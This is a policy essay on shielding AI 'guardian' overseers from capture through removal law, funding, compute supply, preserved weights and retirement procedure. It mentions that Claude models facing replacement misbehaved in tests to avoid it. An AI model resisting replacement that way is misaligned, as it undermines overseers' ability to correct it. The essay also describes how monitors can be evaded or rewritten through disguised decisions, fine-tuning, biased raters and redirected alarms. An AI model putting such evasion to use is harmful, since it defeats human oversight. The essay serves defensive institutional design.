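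On practical grounds, Roberts argued that voters can punish bad government only if they know who is responsible, and that officials whom the president can't fire make that harder to see. He added that such officials don't escape politics, because they come to depend more on Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that the Constitution also values stability and impartiality, and that officials who fear dismissal become servile. Presidents already influenced the FTC by choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and they could fire commissioners who neglected their duties. She warned that without removal protection, a president can defeat a rule that both parties must have seats by firing everyone from the other party, or can fire members until only the chair is left.

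For an AI guardian, Roberts's argument is strongest where the guardian can stop a government from doing what voters elected it to do, and much weaker where the guardian only reports. Voters can't blame a president for something they never hear about, and a president who can dismiss the watchers has some control over what voters hear. Roberts also quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that putting several people in charge tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility", which is a fair objection to having several guardians. If three of five guardians wrongly block an action, the public should at least be able to find out which ones were responsible.

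Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the powers these agencies keep. Congress may have granted those powers only because it expected the agencies to be independent, and the president now controls the agencies. In earlier cases, the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection and left the rest of the law in place. If that happened to a guardian, a president would inherit a working surveillance system with access to everyone it had watched. The guardian's charter should say that if a court strikes down its removal protection, its access ends and its duties pass to another guardian. If the duties lapsed instead, anyone who wanted to get rid of the guardian could do so by challenging the protection in court.

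On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook stay at the Federal Reserve for the time being. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency had published a letter accusing her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Trump called for her resignation on social media within half an hour and fired her five days later. The law allows governors to be removed only "for cause" but does not define the term. The government argued that courts could not review the president's judgment that he had cause, and that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough.

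Roberts, again writing for the Supreme Court, rejected both claims because either would let a president fire governors more or less at will. He also rejected Cook's narrower definition, under which nothing she did before taking office could count. He wrote that cause must be substantial and depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. He said judges should ask whether the charge shows that a governor is unfit or is an excuse to install someone "more congenial". But the Court decided the case on procedure. When Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, settled law already required notice and a hearing before an officer with a fixed and protected term could be removed. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. A post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet these requirements, though an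 exchange of letters would have.

Roberts did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and the president may try again to remove her if he follows the procedure. Under the ruling, courts can also keep a governor in office while the case continues. That matters because lawsuits are slow, and someone trying to capture an institution may need its overseer gone for only a few months.

Roberts relied on history to explain why the Federal Reserve should keep a protection that the FTC lost. The First and Second Banks were largely free of presidential control, and he treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that those banks had no power to regulate anyone. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).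 The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the rule that presidents can fire senior executive officers at will.

The ruling affects many agencies besides the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of commissions without cause. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump had already fired Democratic members of other agencies, including ones that handle job discrimination and unsafe toys. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's wording could give him direct control over nearly all federal employees. At the end of July, the Supreme Court issued its formal judgment and sent Slaughter's case back to the appeals court.

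### Notice without cause

A notice rule alone does little to protect a watchdog from removal, as the case of the US inspectors general shows. These officials monitor federal departments from the inside, and presidents have always been able to fire them without proving misconduct. Since 2022 the law has required a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them by email, with immediate effect, citing changing priorities. Eight sued, and in September a federal judge found that the firings broke the law but refused to reinstate them, because the president could lawfully fire them again after 30 days.

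Cook's position was stronger because her statute limited the reasons for dismissal as well as the procedure. A guardian's governing body needs both protections. If dismissal requires no cause, a hearing only delays it. When a cause is required, a hearing is needed to test whether the stated cause is true.

### Where a US guardian could still be safe

After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect the governing body of a guardian from removal if the guardian sits in the executive branch and issues binding orders. But the Supreme Court's ruling leaves room for some exceptions and concerns only federal executive power.

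Congress could house a guardian within the legislative branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he cited an earlier case that treated investigating and informing as such help. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, already works this way. Its head serves for 15 years, and only Congress can begin his removal. A guardian in Congress could detect and report but not block, because the Court ruled in 1986 that someone whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. That ruling struck down a law that let the head of the GAO order budget cuts. Roberts's point about dependence also applies, since the guardian would be weakest when the president's party controlled both chambers.

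Federal judges have the strongest tenure, as only impeachment can remove them. They can block government actions, but only when someone with a legal right to sue asks them to. A guardian in Congress could supply the evidence and a judge could issue the order. The position of specialized courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges serve fixed terms, is less certain. The ruling expressly leaves their status open, but The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) argues that the ruling's definition of executive power is broad enough to threaten them.

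A body modeled on the Federal Reserve looks unpromising because it would need a predecessor from the country's first decades, and AI oversight has none. Adding a guardian to the Federal Reserve wouldn't solve the problem, because the Supreme Court said it was not approving extra regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

States have more freedom because their own constitutions determine whom a governor can fire, and most states elect their attorney general separately. California could charter a guardian to watch the AI companies based there, but it could not give that guardian authority over federal agencies, and Congress could override much of what the state did.

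A president can't fire the board of a private nonprofit either. AI companies could agree by contract to let a nonprofit guardian inspect their systems and to wait for its approval before taking some actions. The main weakness is that a company can decline to renew the contract. A government can also pressure a nonprofit through its tax status or its donors.

No single president would have legal power over an international body, though a large member state can still persuade the others to do what it wants. In 2002 the United States persuaded other members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, about a year into his second term. A tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back. The United States could also leave such a body.

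Using these homes together is better than relying on any one of them. The limit of two guardians per sponsor should also apply to dismissal, so that nobody can remove the governing bodies of more than two of the five guardians. The United States could meet that limit by placing one guardian each in the executive branch, Congress, a state, a nonprofit and another country. Courts would probably strike down a law that let three of the five veto the president's actions, so their vote would have to serve as a warning for judges or Congress to act on, rather than bind the federal government.

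### Ending a guardian without dismissing it

A captor has at least five ways to get rid of a guardian, even when nobody can dismiss the body that governs it.

| How the guardian ends | Who can do it | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| A new version replaces it | Developer or governing body | Treating any large change in its decisions as a retirement |
| Retraining changes its judgment | Anyone who can alter the weights | Regular checks that the running model matches the certified one |
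| Its host stops running it | Cloud company | A second host under contract, ready to take over |
| The legislature abolishes the office | Legislature, usually with the executive's consent | A place in the constitution, or a delay until after the next election |
| A vacancy stays open | Whoever appoints or confirms the governing body | A rule that the guardian keeps working unchanged in the meantime |

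The first is the easiest to miss because it looks like maintenance. Developers withdraw old models on a commercial schedule, which would also shut down any guardian built on one of them unless its contract prevented this.

Abolition is more visible but also harder to prevent. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can close agencies, break them up or give their powers to others. Jackson's veto of a new charter was enough to end the Second Bank, without Congress acting against it.

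Vacancies have disabled overseers for years at a time. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from US federal employees, needs two members to decide cases. It had fewer than two from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of cases piled up. The Congressional Research Service suggests that one way for Congress to limit presidential control of a commission is to set a minimum number of members needed to act, because the Senate could then stop the commission from acting by refusing to confirm nominees. But anyone who wanted to prevent oversight could use the same rule.

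An AI guardian has an advantage over a human board because it can keep reviewing cases when its governing body has too few members to meet. The charter should require it to do so, and should prohibit anyone from altering the guardian until the seats are full. An appointer who left the seats empty would then have to keep the existing guardian.

### Keeping the old weights

Deleting a model's weights when it is retired destroys the evidence of how it judged, which retiring a person does not do, and makes a wrongful retirement impossible to reverse. The closest existing safeguard is Anthropic's November 2025 commitment to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences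 the model expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

Anthropic gave several reasons, including users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. It also cited safety. In some tests, Claude models facing replacement had misbehaved to avoid it, and a gentler retirement might give them less reason to misbehave.

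Anthropic has since gone further with one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers. In the specification for its models published the same month, Anthropic repeated its promise to preserve weights, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement.

That exception is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot but would be a serious gap for a guardian, because the government that wants the weights deleted may also write the law. The promise also binds only the company that made it, and only while that company exists. Since a guardian's developer is one of its sponsors, the developer shouldn't hold the only copy of the weights.

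Giving out full copies creates a different risk, because someone who steals one can test plans against it in private until a plan gets through. It is better to encrypt the weights and split the key among the five governing bodies, so that any three can recover it. A thief then needs three of the five pieces to use the model, and a saboteur has to destroy three to make it permanently unusable. The encrypted files can be stored in several countries. Somebody also has to keep the specification, the software that runs the model, the tools it could use and the cases it was tested on, or nobody will be able to show how the model would have decided.

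### A procedure for retirement

The protections that Cook won can be adapted for a model. A governing body that wants to retire its guardian would first seal a copy of the weights and state a cause in writing. Acceptable causes might be a failed certification, evidence of tampering, an unrepairable security flaw, or a successor that catches substantially more. The body would then give 30 days' notice, with the evidence, to the public and the other four governing bodies. The four would hold a hearing, and three would have to agree. The certified successor would then run beside the old guardian for 90 days on the same cases, with only the old one voting.

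Someone has to speak for the guardian at the hearing. The model can write its own defense, but anyone who had tampered with it could have shaped that defense too. A human advocate with access to the model's records would be more reliable, and could run the sealed copy to check whether the deployed model still behaves the same way.

The hardest cause to judge is obsolescence, because a better model is nearly always available. A government that wants a more congenial guardian will say that it wants a more capable one. The parallel run helps to tell the difference. Suppose the old and new versions object about equally often across 1,000 cases, but in the 100 that involve the guardian's own appointer, objections fall from 20 to 8. The successor may still be right, if the old version raised false alarms. But the hearing panel now has a short list of disputed cases that people can read for themselves.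 (The panel would therefore need to be able to reopen its decision at the end of the 90 days.)

Under this procedure, a government that captures the guardian's governing body also needs three of the other four bodies to replace the guardian. Otherwise, it could do so the same week. The drawback is that two captured bodies can keep a corrupt guardian in office by voting against its retirement. Requiring only two of the four would fix that but make purges easier. Three seems the better choice, because a corrupt guardian has only one vote in five and its governing body can suspend it in an emergency.

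The procedure is also slow. Notice and the parallel run take four months, a third of the working life of a model that lasts a year. The successor has no vote during the parallel run, but its warnings could still go to the governing bodies. Keeping each guardian for two years would halve the burden of replacement, but the model would be older.

### When a guardian has to stop at once

Removing a faulty guardian is often less urgent than it seems. In the earlier example, three of five guardians must agree to block an action, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one. If one guardian starts objecting to everything, two of the other four must still object to block an action. The share of harmless actions blocked rises from about 0.1% to 1.4%, which is a nuisance but tolerable for a month.

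A guardian that stops objecting to anything is less annoying than one that objects too often, but more dangerous. If approval takes three votes out of five and one guardian always approves, a captor needs to capture only two of the other four. With a 10% chance of capturing each guardian, the captor's chance of success rises from 0.9% to 5.2%.

A guardian's governing body needs the power to suspend it immediately if it leaks the confidential files it reads or attacks the computers it is supposed to watch. Suspension would cut off the guardian's network access and tools but leave its weights intact. Supreme Court Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson offered a useful test of urgency in a footnote to her separate opinion in *Cook*. She wrote that the balance might have been different if the president could point to a real-world injury from Cook's staying in office. Having to keep an officer he wanted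 to fire did not count as one. By the same test, the governing body would be justified in suspending a guardian for leaking files, but not for raising an unwelcome objection.

Captors could also abuse suspension, since they may need a guardian out of the way for only a day. The next table shows how an empty seat changes the number of guardians a captor needs.

| Guardians at work | Votes needed to block | Captured guardians needed to prevent a block | Captured guardians needed to cause one |
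|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With four guardians, no voting rule keeps both numbers at three. Suspending a guardian that never objects and leaving its seat empty doesn't make capture harder, because a captor needs two of the other four either way. The seat needs a replacement, and the preserved weights make that possible within hours. The last certified version before the faulty one could return as a stand-in, as long as it doesn't share the fault. Human institutions have no real equivalent, since a retired judge can return to the bench but can't be restored to an earlier state.

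A few limits would keep suspension from becoming a quiet dismissal. A suspension should lapse after 14 days unless the other governing bodies vote to extend it. A governing body that has suspended the guardian once should need the others' consent to do so again within a year. Any irreversible action already under review should wait until the stand-in is working. All this assumes that the guardian accepts being stopped, even when stopping it is a mistake.

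The worst case is a fault in a base model that two guardians share. Suspending both leaves three at work, and if blocking still takes three votes, capturing any one of them is enough to prevent a block. Earlier versions from the same laboratory may well have the same flaw, so at least one of the two stand-ins should come from a different developer and be certified in advance and tested regularly. That developer must supply no more than one of the other guardians, so that the replacement doesn't give it three in total.

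## Who pays for a guardian and supplies its computing power

A government that can't dismiss an overseer may still be able to weaken it by cutting its funding. In 2008 Hungary's parliament set up a Fiscal Council to check the government's budget figures, and gave its members nine-year terms. In late 2010 the council criticized the newly elected government's budget, and the governing majority cut nearly all of the council's money for 2011. Its economists lost their jobs, and a new law replaced its members. From 2012 the constitution gave the new council a veto over budgets that break the debt rules, which the old council never had, but the new council had almost no staff to check the figures.

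An AI guardian could lose its funding in the same way. It also needs chips, electricity and somewhere to run, so a supplier could weaken it by withholding any of these, even if its budget stayed the same.

### Who can cut the money

| Source of money | Who can cut it | How fast | How visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, or the office that releases the money | At the next budget, or overnight if the office withholds it | A vote is public, but withholding may not be |
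| Own income | The legislature, by changing the law | Usually years | Publicly |
| Formula drawn from another body | The legislature, or whoever has to request the transfer | Months, once reserves run out | A missing request is easy to overlook |
| Industry levy | Whoever approves the rate, or firms that can leave | About a year | Partly |
| Endowment | Nobody, once the founder has paid it in | Years, if the founder adds no more | Publicly, if the accounts are public |
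| Fees from the party overseen | That party | At the next contract | Hardly at all |

Annual appropriation looks like the most exposed of these, but a legislature at least has to cut the money in public. The larger danger may come afterwards, when the executive branch has to pass the money on to the overseer. On October 1, 2025, the White House budget office withheld funds that were legally available to the council serving the US inspectors general. The council hosts websites for many of them, so inspectors general in different departments lost their sites and online fraud-reporting forms at the same time. After two Republican senators objected, the office released part of the money in November. The publicly funded AI laboratories that the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has called for would need protection from this kind of withholding.

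The Federal Reserve funds itself without appropriations. It earns interest on the bonds it owns, pays its costs and hands what remains to the Treasury. When it began losing money in 2022, it kept paying its staff because a central bank can create the money it spends. A guardian could not create money. It could keep the fines it imposed or sell its services to companies, but keeping fines would reward it for objecting more, and selling services would give it a reason to please its customers.

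Levies spread the cost across an industry, but they work badly if one firm pays a large share or firms can choose their overseer. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks. Between 2003 and 2008, Washington Mutual alone supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. Lenders could also switch supervisors by changing their legal form, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 to come under the thrift office. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. The AI industry has fewer large firms than American banking, so a levy would depend heavily on each of them. Every firm would have to pay, and no firm could be allowed to choose its guardian.

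### An agency that stopped asking for money

Congress set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance, so that its funding would not depend on the annual budget process. Its director asks the Federal Reserve for what the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve has to pay, up to a cap. Lenders challenged this arrangement at the Supreme Court, arguing that only Congress may appropriate money. In 2024 the Court ruled against them 7–2, because Congress had passed a law naming the source of the money and its purpose.

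That settled whether the formula was legal, but Congress could still change it. In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap from 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labor costs, to 6.5%, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: Status of Reorganization Efforts* (2026). By then the bureau had a more urgent problem, because its director wasn't requesting the money.

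Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, became acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in February 2025 and requested no money from the Federal Reserve, which funds it. The bureau lived on its reserves, then about $710 million, which officials expected to run out in early 2026, according to KSL's *Trump administration must fund US consumer finance watchdog, judge says*. In November 2025 government lawyers offered a legal justification for not requesting money. The law funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the lawyers read as profits, and the Federal Reserve had been making losses. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the argument at the end of December, calling it a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, as Fortune (2025) reports.

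In January 2026, under her order, Vought asked for $145 million. Two months later a second judge, Edward Davila, ruled that "earnings" means revenues, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026). He ordered the bureau to keep requesting money, with no end date, and warned that the government's reading would expose it to "intermittent defunding" whenever the Federal Reserve's finances worsened. The bureau appealed in May. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB surprisingly appeals Judge Davila's funding decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026) calls the appeal surprising because the bureau was already complying.

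In June, all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore and secure the CFPB's funding (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). In September, a federal court in Oregon issued a third ruling, in a lawsuit by a coalition of state attorneys general. The court held that refusing to request money was unlawful and violated the separation of powers (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*). Vought's successor, Mark Paoletta, therefore has to request the money.

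Three judges have now ordered the bureau to collect its money, but it does much less with it. A court can order an agency to take money more easily than it can order it to be vigilant. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: Significant Changes to Agency Priorities and Workforce*, a follow-up published on December 1, 2026, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Since adopting its new priorities, it has opened one enforcement case, compared with 8 to 56 a year before. Its staff shrank by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026, and its proposal to cut its workforce by 67% is still in litigation. The bureau says that it is reducing the burden of regulation and respecting the limits of its authority.

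A guardian should therefore receive its money on a fixed date, without anyone having to request it. The bureau's reserves also mattered more than its designers may have expected, because they kept it open for most of a year, until a court could rule. A guardian with only a month's cash might have to shut down before its first hearing.

### When the inspected party pays the inspector

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half stayed with the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest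 profit. An independent technical agency repeated the readings at a random sample of the plants, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors under the new system could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as legal. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one and kept misreporting under the old, so the improvement can't have come from hiring more honest people.

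The experiment introduced the central pool together with random assignment and repeat visits, so it can't show how much the pool would have achieved without them. Anyone who adopts only the pool for a guardian is guessing that the pool produced the results.

Standard & Poor's rated bonds more generously once the companies issuing them paid for the ratings, though little else had changed. Its rival Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds where it had most to gain from being generous, because the expected fees were high or the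 issuer's credit was weak.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. An issuer may share more private information with an agency it pays, and after the switch, issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid agencies. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that investor-paid agencies have a bias too, toward ratings that suit the paying investor's position. This bias appears weaker when the rated company has sophisticated investors who would notice it.

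The Gujarat results probably apply best to repeat inspections, which cost much less for a model than for a smokestack. The governing body can rerun a random sample of cases on the preserved copy of the certified model, using computers that the guardian's usual host doesn't control. This would also reveal whether the host had secretly substituted a smaller model.

### Who pays the people who test AI now

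The outside organizations that test AI models are the closest existing equivalent to a guardian, and critics have begun to question their funding. Twelve of them belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which published an open letter about embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. In the letter, the forum said companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". In late November, Bak-Coleman (2026) questioned in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* whether the forum's own members meet that description.

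Bak-Coleman mapped the connections between AI companies, donors and evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how donations can do the most good. Those charities fund the evaluators, and staff move among all three. The chief executive of one evaluator, Guidelight, had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and had run the AI program of a charity in the same network. A board member of METR, which tests what AI agents can do and how risky they are, had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures".

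METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a staff member's conflicts would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies that test to the whole network and suspects that the network fails. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds, but he argues that the problem lies in the structure, whatever the intentions of the people in it.

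His map shows connections, but he doesn't identify an evaluation that money or friendship softened, so his evidence falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. The oil comparison also overlooks that many of the donors give because they think AI is dangerous, so their money could push evaluators toward alarm as easily as toward leniency. But he is right that a watchdog has to be believed, and the public can't easily tell a harmless connection from a harmful one.

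Recusal is a more practical remedy than a ban on hiring from AI companies, because many of the people who know how to test these models have worked at one. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, and that assessors may later take jobs at the companies they assessed. Someone who still holds shares in a company could work on guardians that don't watch that company, and a waiting period could apply before assessors join a company they assessed. For a guardian, the waiting period should also cover the technicians who maintain the model.

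### Pooled funds and trusts

Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is a pooled fund. Each leading AI company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would rotate after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI companies set up, could provide the first money.

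The cost of a guardian shouldn't be an obstacle. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Setting aside 0.05% of that value would provide about $260 million over the lifetime of the deals.

The pool breaks the direct link between a company and its assessor, as the Gujarat pool did. But if contributions are voluntary, companies can still leave. A fund that held one year's spending in reserve could lose one of four equal contributors and continue unchanged for four years. If all four left at once, it would last one year. They would be most likely to leave together after a finding that embarrassed the whole industry, which is when the fund would be most useful. A legal duty to contribute would prevent that, but it would give the legislature some control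 over the money.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through something closer to an endowment, an irrevocable trust from which it can't take the money back. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, board co-chair Carozza announced that Meta had added enough to keep the board running through 2028. Meta is still the trust's only contributor, which Just Security calls a vulnerability.

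In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, recommend that AI companies at a minimum make funding for oversight irrevocable, so that a company cannot take money back because it dislikes a decision. They report that the board has made more than 200 decisions and that Meta must follow its orders to remove or restore posts. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. If Meta's funding had given it control of the board, the record would probably be different, although a high adoption rate could also mean that the board recommends things Meta is willing to do.

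The trust protects what Meta has already paid in, but it can't make Meta pay again. As 2028 approaches, members who want the board to survive will have more reason to avoid a quarrel with Meta. Smaller annual payments that always kept three years of funding in the trust would be safer. If Meta then skipped a payment, the board would have three years to look for another funder and to tell the public what had happened.

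A full endowment needs no renewal. With a return of 4% a year after inflation, $1 billion would support a guardian costing $40 million a year indefinitely. But if computing needs raised that cost by 20% a year, the money would run out in about 11 years. An endowment therefore suits the governing body, its lawyers and its investigators, whose costs grow slowly. Computing power needs a source that grows with the activity the guardian watches.

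### A full budget and too little computing

A cloud company can weaken a guardian without ending its contract, for example by giving its jobs low priority, leaving it on old chips while other customers move to new ones, or raising the price at renewal. Even if the company does nothing hostile, a guardian with a fixed amount of computing power falls behind as the people it watches use more AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that a guardian has enough computing power to review 1,000 decisions a day in depth, and that it catches 90% of the dangerous ones it reviews. The organization it watches makes 1,000 decisions a day, so the guardian reviews all of them. The organization then hands more of its work to AI agents and makes 3,000 decisions a day. With the same computing power, the guardian can review only a random third of them, and its chance of catching any particular dangerous decision drops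 from 90% to 30%.

It could put the decisions in a queue instead. The backlog would grow by 2,000 a day, and after a month a new decision would wait about 60 days. If decisions took effect before review, the review would come too late for many of them. If decisions had to wait for review, officials would soon demand exemptions, with good reason.

Taking a quick look at every decision first helps more. If a quick look takes a tenth of the computing power of a full review, checking all 3,000 decisions uses as much as 300 full reviews and leaves enough for 700. If the 700 most suspicious decisions include 80% of the dangerous ones, the guardian would catch 72% of all dangerous decisions. But someone who has learned what the quick look detects can disguise a dangerous decision so that it doesn't seem suspicious. If the guardian fully reviewed only the most suspicious decisions, it would catch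 none of the disguised ones, so it has to keep choosing some of its full reviews at random.

The shortage does far more damage when three of five guardians must agree to block a decision, because three guardians checking separate random samples rarely review the same decision.

| How the five guardians use their computing | Chance of blocking a dangerous decision |
|---|---|
| Each reviews everything, as before the growth | 99% |
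| Each reviews its own random third | 16% |
| All review the same random third | 33% |
| Each reviews its own random 29%, and one objection sends the decision to all five | 78% |

The arrangement in the bottom row recovers most of the loss with the same computing power. It reserves about an eighth of each guardian's capacity for reviewing decisions that another guardian has objected to. If guardians wrongly object to 5% of harmless decisions, nearly all of these objections would be false alarms. The guardians would have to tell one another which decisions they objected to, but they could withhold their reasons until all five had voted.

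A budget would not show this shortage. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish two figures, the time they take to build and the time they take to check. A guardian could publish similar figures, such as the share of decisions it reviewed in full and how long decisions waited for review. If a supplier began rationing the guardian's computing power, these figures would soon get worse. Publishing them a few weeks late would stop a captor from using them to pick the day when coverage is thinnest.

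Better still, a guardian's charter could set its computing power as a share of what the overseen organization uses. If the share is 2%, an organization that increases its AI use from 100 units to 300 has to raise the guardian's allowance from 2 units to 6. This would give the organization a reason to understate its use or move work to machines nobody counts. Its cloud provider's bills would be a useful check, unless the guardian also oversees the provider.

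### Spare hosts and reserved chips

A guardian that needs 100 units of computing could rent 100 from each of two cloud companies and pay for twice what it uses. Renting 50 from each of three would cost a quarter less. Two would run the guardian, and the third would hold an encrypted copy of the model and keep its 50 units on standby. The guardian would still have its 100 units if any one company failed or stopped serving it. The companies should use different electricity grids so that one power cut doesn't shut down several of them. Running the same test cases on both active hosts every day would show whether one had become slower or was giving different answers.

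Reserved capacity, meaning chips that a supplier promises to keep available for several years at a fixed price, protects against shortages and sudden price rises. It protects less well against a supplier with a strong motive to break the promise. If one of the supplier's largest customers would gain 100 from a week without the guardian, and the supplier would owe 10 in damages for cutting it off, the customer can easily cover the damages. The contract would need a penalty larger than the customer's gain, and few suppliers would sign that.

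Machines that the governing body owns are harder to take away, but they are expensive, age within a few years, and still need electricity and a building. A sensible compromise is to own enough machines to keep reviewing the most dangerous kinds of decision, such as changes to who commands the armed forces or who can alter the guardians, and to rent the rest.

Each host, like each sponsor, may support at most two guardians. Five guardians with two active hosts each fill ten places, so they need at least five separate cloud companies. There may not be five with enough modern chips and no stake in the companies being monitored, in which case governments or universities would have to build some of the capacity themselves.

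As with a government and its favored laboratory, ties to guardians are safer when they overlap. If Lab A builds the models for guardians 1 and 2 and its parent company hosts those same guardians, the company can influence only those two. If the company hosts guardians 3 and 4 instead, it can influence all four. A company that both builds models and rents out computing power should therefore host only guardians it has built, and a government that pays for a guardian directly should pay for the one whose governing body it already appoints.

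## Who trains a guardian and who can change it

Even if a guardian has a secure budget and its own machines, someone can still rewrite it. Human overseers hardly face this danger. A government that dislikes a judge's rulings can try to persuade, threaten or replace the judge, but it can't edit the judge's beliefs. The closest human parallel is probably education. From 1976 to 1999, an American institute ran a two-week economics course for federal judges. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) found that judges who attended later ruled against regulators more often. But they knew they were attending a course, and they could ignore what it taught.

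A developer can change a model's judgment overnight while its name, certificate and reputation stay the same. Models that behave differently can also share a name. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the commercial version, not the one Anthropic adapts for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

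### Seven points of control

| Point of control | Who usually holds it | How soon a change takes effect | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer | Months | New weights, which nobody can simply read |
| Training data | Developer, its data suppliers, and anyone whose writing it collects | At the next training run | The files, if the developer keeps them |
| Model specification | Developer or governing body | When someone next trains the model on it | A new text, easy to compare with the old |
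| Feedback on behavior | Human raters, scoring models, and whoever instructs them | Days to weeks | Scores and instructions, seldom public |
| Later fine-tuning | Anyone who can alter the weights | Hours to days | New weights, and perhaps little visible change in behavior |
| System prompt | Whoever operates the model | Minutes | A few lines of text, if the operator logs them |
| Tools | Operator and host | At once | Software settings, while the model stays the same |

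A base model costs so much to train that a governing body has to use one that a laboratory already offers. Any bias in that model passes to every guardian built on it. More people can alter the training data, including some who have never met the developer, because much of it comes from the public internet.

The specification is the most visible point of control, but it has no effect until someone trains the model to follow it. In much of this training, people or scoring models rate the model's answers, and the model learns to give more of the kinds they rate highly. If the raters' instructions penalize "alarmist" answers, the guardian will learn to raise fewer alarms, whatever its specification requires. If five laboratories each trained a guardian with the same scoring model, its owner could influence all five guardians, as a shared sponsor could.

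Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on a finished model. For a guardian, it is probably the most dangerous of the seven because it is quick and cheap and can change the model's judgment in a few kinds of case while leaving the rest alone. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation, is even faster to change but easier to inspect. Tools include the databases a guardian can search and the channel that carries its alarms. Someone could keep those alarms from being seen, without changing the model, by redirecting them to a mailbox nobody reads.
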